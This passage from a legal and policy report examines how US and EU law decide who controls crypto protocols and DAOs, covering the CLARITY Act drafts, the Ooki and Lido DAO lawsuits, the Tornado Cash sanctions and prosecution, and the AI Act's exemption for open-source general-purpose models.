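The draft does not rank these signs or specify how many are enough, and each is a matter of degree ("the extent to which" something is true). This would let the SEC respond to arrangements nobody has thought of yet and make the test harder to evade by adjusting one number. But nobody could apply the test with confidence until the SEC had written its rules, and a commission with different members might write them differently.

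On concentration alone, the Senate draft is much more lenient than the House bill. The founder and the company, with 23%, fail the House test but are well below the Senate draft's 49% threshold. Even if the SEC counted all four allies as one group, their 42% would still be below it.

The new name, "coordinated control", is also broader than the test itself. It suggests that the test covers separate holders who coordinate, but the signs of control that relate to people still refer to one person or a group "under common control". The Senate's combined text of July 2026 went a little further in addressing coordination. It directed the SEC to focus on activities relevant to actual control when deciding whether people are acting in concert, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). Investors who merely attend the same conferences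 should therefore not count as one group, but allies who repeatedly decide a protocol's upgrades together might. The SEC would still have to show that the allies were acting together and had not simply reached the same view.

### Emergency powers and the firms at the edge

Many protocols have a security council, a small committee that can pause the contracts during an attack. The May draft would not count this as coordinated control if the powers are temporary, no one can use them alone, and the protocol has published the rules in advance. Cohen and colleagues warn that a council with wider powers, such as setting fees or approving upgrades, could lose this protection. Whether an admin key counts as control could therefore depend on what powers it gives and how many people must approve its use, much as in the Danish test.

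The July text also contains American counterparts to ideas in the European Commission's consultation. The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) describes a requirement that crypto firms set up risk-management programmes before they send customers' trades through a DeFi protocol, and a voluntary scheme in which a federal standards agency would check a protocol's security and let it display a seal. Neither measure requires proof that somebody controls the protocol. The SEC would write separate rules on how people who do control a protocol must comply with existing securities law.

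### A stalled bill and the SEC's own guidance

The House passed its bill on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour. The Senate Banking Committee approved its version on 14 May 2026 by 15 votes to 9. In July, Senate Republicans combined it with a bill from the Agriculture Committee into a 616-page text, according to Galaxy's *CLARITY's Combined Text Is Here. Now It Needs Votes*.

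The bill needed 60 votes in the full Senate. On 15 September a motion to take it up failed by 49 votes to 50, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it. Galaxy had said in May that the hardest disputes were over interest on stablecoins, ethics rules for officials and the liability of software developers for illegal payments, so the definition of control does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

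EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for further action on 22 October. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Even if the Senate passes it, the two chambers would have to agree on one text, and so choose between a 20% limit and a 49% indicator.

The SEC has acted without a new statute. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in November 2025 that most crypto-assets are not securities. In March 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, issued joint guidance that sorts tokens into categories. The guidance may replace Hinman's informal standard in practice, but it does not turn the House's 20% limit or the Senate's five signs into law. A later commission could also withdraw the guidance more easily than Congress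 could repeal a statute.

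## Ooki DAO, Lido DAO and the search for someone to hold responsible

Congress has not agreed on when a blockchain counts as decentralised, so American courts have had to decide cases without a definition. In three California lawsuits since 2022, a regulator, the victims of a theft and an investor each sued a DAO. The judges used older law on partnerships and unincorporated groups to decide whether anyone could be sued.

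### A company that gave its protocol to its users

According to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, the company bZeroX ran the bZx Protocol on Ethereum from 2019 to 2021. Users could put up collateral and trade with borrowed money, betting that one crypto-asset would rise or fall against another. bZeroX did not register or check who its customers were, although the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires both of firms that offer such trades to the public.

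In August 2021 the company handed control of the protocol to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. Holders of its governance token would now vote on changes, while trading carried on as before. The founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, were open about one purpose of the transfer. The CFTC's court papers quote a call with the community in which they explained that regulators might soon ask them to comply with the rules, and that there would be nothing they could do because they had "given it all to the community".

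In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO the same day. The agency defined the DAO as the token holders who had voted on how to run the protocol. Since the DAO had no office or directors, the CFTC served the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick later ordered the CFTC to serve the founders too, as token holders.

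Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so Orrick entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023, holding that the DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act (Baker McKenzie, *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person and Orders the Shutdown*, 2023). The judgment imposed a $643,542 penalty and a permanent injunction (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). In a statement the next day, the CFTC (2023) said the order also banned the DAO from trading and registering, and applied to the companies hosting its website.

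The founders had expected the transfer to leave nobody whom a regulator could hold responsible, but the court held the DAO itself responsible. A default judgment is weak authority, though, because the judge heard no defence from the DAO on whether it had broken the law. The order was also easiest to enforce against the website, because the ordinary companies that hosted it could take it down but had no power over the smart contracts on Ethereum.

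The Danish FSA cites the case when it discusses partnerships, but Orrick treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose that has not registered as a company. The judgment is against the DAO alone. In a general partnership, each partner is also personally liable for the group's debts, so the partnership label is much more alarming for token holders.

### Sarcuni and the token holders' own money

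A court in southern California had already used that label in March 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a private lawsuit over the same protocol. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of the protocol's developers into giving away the keys to some of its contracts, then emptied users' accounts. A group of users who had lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership and that the people and firms holding its tokens were the partners.

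The judge let the claim proceed. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the ruling means that a DAO without a company or other legal wrapper could be a general partnership, and anyone who held its governance token at the relevant time could be jointly and severally liable. A claimant may collect the whole sum from any one partner, who is left to recover the others' shares from them, so someone with a thousandth of the tokens could, in principle, receive a demand for the full $1.7 million.

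The ruling decided only that the users had a case to argue. According to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, the court found that they had adequately alleged a partnership. At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's version of the facts is true. The partnership theory was still very broad, because it did not distinguish an investment fund from someone who had bought a few tokens and forgotten about them.

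### Which of Lido's investors were partners?

Lido DAO runs a much larger business. Its users deposit ether, and Lido passes it to validators, whose computers confirm new entries on the Ethereum blockchain and earn rewards for doing so. Users receive 90% of the rewards, and the validators and Lido receive 5% each. With over $30 billion of ether deposited, Lido's share came to around $50 million a year. Holders of its governance token, LDO, vote on matters such as which validators to use.

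Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued Lido in December, arguing that LDO was a security it should have registered. Two of Lido's three founders lived far from the United States and nobody seemed to know where the third was, so Samuels also sued four investment firms as partners in Lido.

In November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim proceed against three of the four investors. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Chhabria also had to decide which LDO holders were carrying on the business. Samuels proposed counting only those able to take a meaningful part in running it, a narrower group than in *Sarcuni*.

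| Investor | What it bought, according to Samuels | Its part in running Lido, according to Samuels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO, a tenth of all tokens | Helped guide Lido's development and contributed research and code | Claim proceeds |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million of LDO | Announced that it would take part in governance, and gave its opinion on Lido's focus | Claim proceeds |
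| Dragonfly | $25 million of LDO, and later more | Used its tokens to vote for the later sale to itself | Claim proceeds, though Chhabria found it a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | An unknown part of a sale of 30 million LDO | None, although one of its founders had praised Lido | Claim dismissed |

Chhabria dismissed Robot Ventures from the case because Samuels had not alleged that it did anything beyond buying tokens. Lido had publicly called the firm a key strategic partner, but Chhabria gave that no weight without some sign that the firm had taken part in governance. If such evidence emerges, Samuels may ask to add the firm to the case again.

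The investors argued that Lido DAO could not be a partnership because partners must normally all agree before someone new joins, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria answered that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders had presumably done so when they designed Lido to admit anyone who bought tokens. Two of the firms also argued that each partner must have ultimate control of the business. He rejected this too, reasoning that the partnership as a whole must have that control and each partner needs only a share in managing the business.

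Chhabria's reasoning covers more people than the House bill's governance condition. The bill's condition does not cover allies who cannot direct one another's votes, like the four token holders in the earlier example, but under Chhabria's reasoning those four might well be partners.

### "Just software"

At first nobody appeared in court for Lido itself. In July 2024 LDO holders voted on a Lido DAO proposal to pay a Delaware company called Dolphin CL up to 200,000 DAI (about $200,000) to ask the court to dismiss the case against the DAO. According to the proposal, the vote might help Samuels argue that the DAO was capable of taking part in a lawsuit, but staying silent had not helped Ooki DAO.

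Dolphin told the court that Lido was autonomous software, not a group of people, and that anyone could launch a copy because the code was available under a free open-source licence. Chhabria was not persuaded. According to Samuels, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Samuels was suing whoever operated this copy of the code, not the code itself. The licence lets other people start their own Lido, but that has no bearing on who runs the existing one.

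The order did not decide whether the three firms were partners. Any partner would also be free to show that some of Samuels's losses came from acts before it joined. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that on 3 September 2025 the court further ruled that the defence had waived any right to arbitration by litigating for many months before asking for it. The dispute therefore stayed in court, and the partnership question remained undecided.

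Taking part in a protocol's governance does not make an investor liable for everything that happens on it. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, people who had bought scam tokens through Uniswap sued its developers and investors because they could not find the scammers. They lost in the trial court, and a federal appeals court also ruled against their securities claims in February 2025. Donoho reads the decision to mean that someone who merely writes an exchange's smart contracts is not the seller of what other people trade there. Chhabria had already distinguished the trial court's ruling because Samuels was suing over a token that Lido itself had issued and promoted.

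### The small holder who votes

A person might buy a governance token as a speculative investment, never vote, and later learn that a court considers them a partner in a business with millions of dollars in debts. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, covers the objection that such buyers face potentially limitless exposure, and the reply that the DAO could have formed a legal entity to protect them. Chhabria makes a related point about the investors, which is that partners can limit their liability through the partnership agreement or by choosing a different kind of partnership.

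That reply works well against founders and large funds, who have lawyers and could have insisted on a legal entity, but it is much weaker against someone with 100 tokens, who cannot make a DAO incorporate.

The narrower test in *Samuels* protects small holders better, because it does not treat passive holders as partners, whatever the size of their stake. Some of the defendants argued that Samuels's 132 tokens made him a partner too, and so equally at fault for the failure to register them. Chhabria found no sign that Samuels had jointly carried on the business. The facts alleged did not show that Robot Ventures had done so either, although it was a professional investor and had probably bought far more tokens.

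But under the narrower test, participation is what makes someone liable, so a cautious investor will stop participating. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the agency's action against Ooki DAO partly for this reason. She thought that defining the group by who had voted would discourage people from taking part in governance, and would treat someone who voted for better customer checks like someone who voted against them. In *Samuels*, small holders have some protection because the theory covers only holders whose participation is meaningful, but the order sets no minimum number of tokens.

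### "Control or sufficient influence"

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, avoids the question of partnership. Under its standards, countries should make crypto firms register or obtain a licence, identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In guidance from October 2021, the FATF accepted that a DeFi program is not itself such a firm, but said that the program's creators, owners or operators, or anyone else with "control or sufficient influence" over the arrangement, may count as one if they provide or actively facilitate the service.

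The guidance lists several indicators that help to identify these people:

- They have control or sufficient influence over the assets, or over parts of the service's protocol.
- They have a continuing business relationship with users, even if it operates through a smart contract or a voting system.
- They profit from the service.
- They can set or change its parameters, such as fees.

The list is illustrative, and the FATF did not say how many indicators are enough. But it told countries to disregard what a service calls itself, and observed that services often call themselves decentralised when somebody has control or sufficient influence. Someone who holds governance tokens has no duties under the guidance unless they have control or sufficient influence over the business.

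The FATF's "sufficient influence" test covers people whom the House bill leaves out. An investor that writes code, advises on strategy and introduces business partners, as Paradigm allegedly did for Lido, might meet it even if it could never win a vote alone. But the test creates uncertainty, because influence, unlike a share of the votes, has no obvious cut-off point.

Countries have also found the test hard to apply. In its June 2025 implementation review, the FATF reported that they still had difficulty identifying the people and companies that provide crypto services. If a country can find nobody in control of a service, the FATF's 2021 guidance suggests that it monitor the risks and, where appropriate, require a regulated firm to be involved. This resembles the European Commission's idea of placing duties on the firms that connect customers to DeFi.

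### How few people decide

These tests all assume somebody is usually in control. In *DeFi Risks and the Decentralisation Illusion*, published by the Bank for International Settlements in December 2021, Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf argued that this is close to inevitable, because nobody can write code that anticipates every event, and somebody has to be able to decide what happens when the code has no answer. They also compared how various blockchains first distributed their tokens, and found that insiders often received a substantial share. This is evidence of who held power at the start, but some insiders may have sold their tokens since.

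In 2022 the analytics company Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. The finding is consistent with Born and colleagues' figures but has the same weakness, because some large addresses belong to exchanges that hold customers' tokens.

Low turnout can concentrate power further, as in Lido's vote to hire Dolphin. The founders had created 1 billion LDO, putting 36% into the treasury and giving 64% to themselves and early investors. Holders cast only 51.19 million LDO in the vote, about 5% of the supply, all in favour. At that turnout, someone with 26 million tokens could have decided the result alone, though that is only 2.6% of the supply and far below the House bill's 20% limit. Paradigm had bought almost twice as many tokens in 2021 as were cast in the entire vote. But holders have little reason to vote on an uncontested proposal,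 so a disputed one might have drawn many more votes.

### One controlled resource is enough

Votes are only one kind of power. A token might have thousands of active voters while a single company holds all its reserves. Zhang and colleagues therefore list an asset's critical resources, such as its admin keys, the power to create tokens, the setting of rewards and the custody of reserves, and count the minimum number of independent parties needed to control each one. If that number is one for any resource connected with governance, token creation, yield or redemption, they class the whole asset as centralised, however dispersed power is elsewhere. If the only concentration is in ownership, trading or transparency, they class it as a hybrid.

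The reasoning is that a system is only as decentralised as its least decentralised resource. A custodian who can refuse to release the reserves can stop holders from redeeming their tokens, however fairly they vote on everything else. An average across all the resources would hide that power.

Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to the 100 largest crypto-assets by market value on 19 November 2025. They report 45 as decentralised, 39 as centralised and 8 as hybrid, which leaves 8 unaccounted for. They class XRP as centralised, although people often describe it as decentralised. One foundation publishes the default list of computers the network trusts to confirm transactions, and the company Ripple controls the scheduled release of tokens it holds in reserve.

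They do not always follow their own rule. Wrapped Bitcoin (WBTC) is a token on Ethereum that represents bitcoin held by a custodian, BitGo. Changes to its contracts need eight signatures, but BitGo alone controls the reserves and the creation of tokens. Under their rule, WBTC should count as centralised, but they class it as a hybrid, so their count of 39 may be too low.

The rule can also be too strict. Its list of critical resources includes the emergency power to pause contracts, so an asset would count as centralised if one person could halt trading during an attack, even if that person could do nothing else. Someone who could rewrite all the asset's code would be treated the same way. The Danish FSA's test for editing access distinguishes better between these cases, because it depends on what the holder can change.

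In another respect the rule is lenient, because a token counts as centralised only if a single party controls it. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, issues a token called cbETH that represents staked ether. The company can create the tokens, pause them and block particular users, and it holds the keys to the ether behind them, so cbETH is centralised. Lido's equivalent, stETH, counts as decentralised because no one party can act alone. Pausing Lido's contracts requires three members of a committee of six, and reporting the data used to calculate rewards requires five members of a separate group of nine. Samuels's case against Lido does not depend on finding a single controller, because a partnership needs at least two people.

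## Tornado Cash and software that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where crypto payments come from. Three members of a committee can pause Lido's contracts, but nobody can pause Tornado Cash's core contracts, because its developers gave up their power over them in 2020. The US government later imposed sanctions on the service and prosecuted its founders. The courts then had to decide how far the law applies to code that no one controls, and what the people around that code are responsible for.

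### What the service did and who could change it

Anyone who connects an Ethereum account to a person can follow that person's other payments. A mixer makes these payments harder to trace by pooling deposits from many people, so that an observer can't tell whose money is coming out. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeal ruling on the sanctions, Judge Don Willett (2024) explains that a payment is easy to trace when the pool has one depositor and very hard to trace when it has thousands. In Tornado Cash, smart contracts do the pooling.

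Some users of Tornado Cash had lawful reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of the people who challenged the sanctions, used it to donate to Ukraine without drawing the attention of Russian hackers. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, used it to launder stolen crypto-assets.

A group of developers that included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants, to remove their control. At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable. A developer can make any changeable contract unchangeable, but cannot reverse the change.

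The developers kept building around the pools and announced a DAO with a governance token, TORN. Its holders can vote on new projects and some optional features but cannot change the pools. To vote, they must lock their tokens in a governance contract, which most have never done. Another contract keeps a register of relayers, outside operators who process withdrawals for a fee. On most of these withdrawals, the contract collects a charge from the relayer and pays it to the holders who have locked their tokens. Both contracts can still be changed. So some people could earn money from a business around the pools even though nobody could change the pools.

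### The sanctions of August 2022

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed sanctions on the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and an address that accepted donations, barring Americans from dealing with any of them. In November OFAC replaced this with a new listing that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. OFAC said that North Korea's Lazarus Group had used the software, but did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled it.

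According to WorldECR (2025), OFAC said that more than $7 billion had been laundered through Tornado Cash since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen. Prosecutors later put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion, so OFAC's figure presumably includes much lawful money.

Six Tornado Cash users sued. OFAC had relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The case therefore raised three questions: whether Tornado Cash was a foreign person or entity, whether its smart contracts were property, and whether it had an interest in them.

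In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas decided all three for the government. The judge compared smart contracts to vending machines, which also carry out a standing offer without an employee. He reasoned that even a smart contract that nobody can change is a type of contract, and so a type of property, in a passage quoted in Blockworks' *Judge backs US Treasury over Tornado Cash sanctions controversy*.

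### Why the Fifth Circuit held that the pools are not property

On 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on the second question alone. Willett, writing for the court, started from the ordinary meaning of property as something a person can own. Owners can usually use a thing, dispose of it and keep others away from it. After the ceremony nobody could keep anyone away from the pools, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

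The government pointed out that OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett replied that a person could own everything on OFAC's list, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services in any case.

A contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools has nobody on the other side. The government had compared the pools to a vending machine, and Willett used that comparison to reject its argument. A vending machine's owner can restock it, change the prices or unplug it, but the developers of Tornado Cash could not shut down the pools even if they wanted to keep North Korea out. The Danish FSA reasons in much the same way when it looks for someone able to make an agreement with the user.

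A service, on Willett's reading, involves human effort. The pools involve none, so they are tools that people use in providing a service.

The government also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. But unlike the pools, a patent has an owner, and the fees came from the relayer register, not the pools. The government also had not produced evidence that any foreign national had locked tokens to receive those fees.

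The ruling binds only the courts of one region, and it left in place the sanctions on contracts that could still be changed, as Sidley explains in *Fifth Circuit Issues Rare Finding* (2024). Willett saw a practical difference between changeable and unchangeable contracts, because developers who wanted to comply could disconnect a changeable one. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the pools.

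Ether that the Lazarus Group deposits in a pool still belongs to the group, which was already on the sanctions list, so the ruling did not permit Americans to deal in it.

### The delisting in 2025

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* quotes the Treasury's stated reason, the "novel legal and policy issues" that arise from using financial sanctions where technology and law are still changing. The Treasury went further than the court had required. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the delisting covered the website as well as the smart contracts, but Semenov remained under sanctions.

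The Treasury argued that this gave the plaintiffs everything they could win, so their lawsuit was moot. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the plaintiffs answered within days that OFAC could not avoid a judgment this way. They presumably wanted a judgment because OFAC could put a name back on the list after removing it.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Unlike *Van Loon*, which concerned the legal status of the software, the criminal case concerned Storm's conduct, so the prosecutors did not need to show that anybody owned the pools. They charged him in New York with three conspiracies: to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to violate sanctions.

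Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the charges. He argued that he had only written code, which the constitutional right to free speech protects, and that the service never controlled its users' money. Failla rejected both arguments in 2024. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*, she found that this right does not protect what code does when it runs. She also read the law on money transmission as requiring only that a defendant played some part in transferring funds, whether or not he controlled them.

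So Failla did not apply a control test. On her reading, giving up control of the pools was no defence to the money-transmission charge if Storm went on helping money to move. Coin Center, which had filed a brief supporting Storm, criticised her in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* for not addressing the serious issues and for setting a dangerous precedent. If playing any part in a transfer is enough to support the charge, it is hard to say how little a programmer must do to be safe.

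Before the trial, prosecutors dropped part of the money-transmission charge. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* links this to a Justice Department memo on which crypto cases to prioritise, and cautions that the change did not settle the legal question. Under the rest of the charge, prosecutors still accused Storm of knowingly helping to move criminal money.

In August 2025, after a trial of nearly four weeks, the jury convicted him on that count and could not agree on the other two. The conviction carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to The Record's *Tornado Cash cofounder dodges money laundering conviction, found guilty of lesser charge*. Failla declared a mistrial on the undecided counts, which is not an acquittal, so prosecutors can try them again. The journalist David Z. Morris reported that she refused to send Storm to jail after the verdict and remarked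 that there were many possible grounds for appeal, which his lawyers intended to use.

In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described Storm as having operated the business that moved the money. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025) doesn't show whether the jury saw it the same way, because jurors could only mark "guilty" or "not guilty" for each count. They may have blamed him for running a business around the pools, for writing the pools, or for both. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether publishing code is a crime.

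A Dutch court reportedly convicted Pertsev, another founder, of money laundering, and he was appealing when Willkie (2025) described the case in August. The American charges against Semenov, the third founder, were still pending then.

### Responsibility for what surrounds the code

These cases dealt with several parts of Tornado Cash, and the answer to "who controls it?" differs for each.

| Part | Who could change or stop it | How the law treated it |
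|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Nobody, since 2020 | The Fifth Circuit held that they are not property |
| Governance contract and relayer register | People with power to alter them | The ruling left the sanctions in place, and the Treasury lifted them in 2025 |
| Website | Whoever ran it | The Treasury blacklisted it in 2022 and delisted it in 2025 |
| DAO and its token holders | The voters, within the DAO's limited powers | OFAC called Tornado Cash an entity under the DAO, and the Fifth Circuit took no position |
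| Developers | Each could stop their own work | A jury convicted Storm on one count, and Semenov remained under sanctions after the delisting |

A regulator applying a control test to the pools would correctly find no controller. It could still hold people responsible for the website, the register and the fees, as the Danish FSA does when it requires a licence from a company that runs only the app. But none of them can switch off the pools. The Danish FSA notes in a footnote that nobody can delete or decommission a financial service built on unchangeable contracts.

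Acting against what surrounds the software may still reduce the harm. Without the website, fewer people are likely to use the pools, and if the lawful users leave, the criminals who stay have fewer people to hide among. But this works by driving away people like Almeida, who have done nothing wrong.

### A defect in the law or a proper limit

One argument for calling the result a defect is that North Korea uses laundered crypto-assets to pay for its weapons programmes. If the government can sanction a mixer that somebody controls but not one that nobody controls, the tool that is harder to stop gets better legal treatment. Developers also have a reason to make their code unchangeable before anyone complains about it. Storm's conviction weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because a developer who published a mixer and then had no further involvement, with no website and no income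 from it, would be much harder to prosecute for running a business.

On the other side, the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department's Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* stresses that Congress gave OFAC power only over the property of certain people. The practical objection is that sanctions usually work by freezing an owner's assets or pressing the owner to behave differently, but the pools have no owner. The burden fell instead on users, including some who had not chosen to use the pools. Willett noted that anyone can send crypto-assets to a stranger through the pools without asking, and that the stranger might then be liable for receiving them.

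The two sides are partly answering different questions. Willett accepted that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions power has real drawbacks, but he considered it Congress's job to fix a statute from 1977. His reading of "property" is persuasive, but a new law might still be useful against code that nobody controls, because a ban on *using* something does not require an owner. A control test cannot establish whether such a ban would justify the burden on lawful users.

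A law could also apply before developers give up control of their software. Until the ceremony in 2020, Tornado Cash's developers could have changed the pools or shut them down, so they could have complied with a duty to assess the risks of giving up that control. A company that has trained an AI model but has not yet released the weights is in the same position.

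## The AI Act's open-source exemption and how the Commission reads it

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Three of the duties do not apply if the model is released under a free and open-source licence. To qualify, a provider has to publish certain things and let other people use them freely, but it does not have to show that it has given up control.

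Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission relies on the guidelines when it enforces the rules, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Which duties the exemption lifts

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
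|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to businesses that build the model into their own products | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Yes | Yes |
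| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for the AI Office covers the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing power and energy consumption. The version for other businesses covers the model's intended tasks, what they need to integrate it, and where its training data came from. Article 53(2) removes both documentation duties for open-source models, and Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative.

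The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, according to recital 104, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider complied with copyright law. The duties in the last row of the table apply only to systemic-risk models, so providers of ordinary closed models do not have them either.

A provider has duties only if it places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions that an open-source release can count as placing a model on the market even when the model is free. The Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research. So the exemption mostly matters to organisations that give a model away as part of a commercial activity, and its harder conditions concern how they may still earn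 money.

### Two compute thresholds

Whether the exemption is relevant depends partly on two thresholds for computation, measured in floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, and a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count. The duties in the table don't apply to models that are not general-purpose, so those models need no exemption.

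Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, and its provider loses the exemption whatever the licence.

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments), then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^24 operations, so an open-source licence can bring the exemption. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model comes to 1.2 × 10^25, and an open-source licence no longer brings the exemption.

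The provider of the second model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, a standard that rises as other models improve. It cannot argue that safeguards have made the model harmless, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model loses its systemic-risk status and the open-source exemption presumably becomes available again.

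The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. This power may matter for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The developer does not have to count the computing power used to train the stronger model, so a capable model might stay below the 10^25 threshold.

### A separate exclusion for open-source systems

Article 2(12) also refers to free and open-source licences, but it concerns AI systems rather than models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Article 2(12) exempts an open-source system from the whole Act unless the system is high-risk, falls under the bans in Article 5 or is subject to transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

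Suppose a programmer publishes an open-source app that identifies birds from photos, using somebody else's open general-purpose model. The app probably falls outside the Act. The model's provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the content used to train the model, because the rules for models continue to apply when a model is part of a system.

Article 25(4), which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has amended, is a third provision on open-source suppliers. Someone who supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers who publish open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. On this wording, a developer with no general duty to write documentation might still owe information to a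 company that builds, say, a recruitment system on its model. It is unclear how that would work if the company had downloaded the weights without the developer's knowledge. The rule will not apply before December 2027.

### Two reasons for the exemption

Recital 102 gives two reasons for treating open models more lightly, and the European Commission repeats both. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They are also already transparent if the provider has published the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, so they need less separate documentation.

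The transparency argument works well for some of the documentation. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can test what the model does, and may learn more than they would from the provider's account. But the weights do not show how much energy the training took, how the provider filtered the data or which tests it ran before release, and an exempt provider does not have to document any of this.

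Transparency also does not explain why the exemption covers the duty to appoint an EU representative. The representative gives the AI Office someone in the EU to deal with, which published weights cannot do. The innovation argument fits better, because the exemption spares a small developer outside the EU a cost it might not be able to afford. Even so, the exemption is nearly the reverse of the crypto tests. Those tests are used mainly to find a person who can owe duties, whereas the AI Act excuses an identified provider from making itself easy to reach.

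### The four rights a licence must give

A licence qualifies for the exemption only if it gives people the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the provider has all the usual duties. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission calls for a "truly" free and open-source licence, so a provider cannot qualify merely by calling its licence open.

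*Access* means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may still take reasonable security measures, such as verifying users' identities, as long as these do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

*Use* means that the provider will not charge for using the model or rely on its intellectual property to restrict what people do with it. The licence may require users to credit the provider and to pass on the model, or models derived from it, under the same or comparable terms.

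*Modification* means that anyone can change the model freely, and *redistribution* means that they can pass on the original or their own version. Someone who improves an open model can sell the result as a closed product, unless the licence requires modified versions to be released under the same terms.

The European Commission gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- People may use the model only for research or non-commercial purposes.
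- They may not redistribute the model or its components.
- They need a further licence once they have more than a certain number of users.
- They need a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

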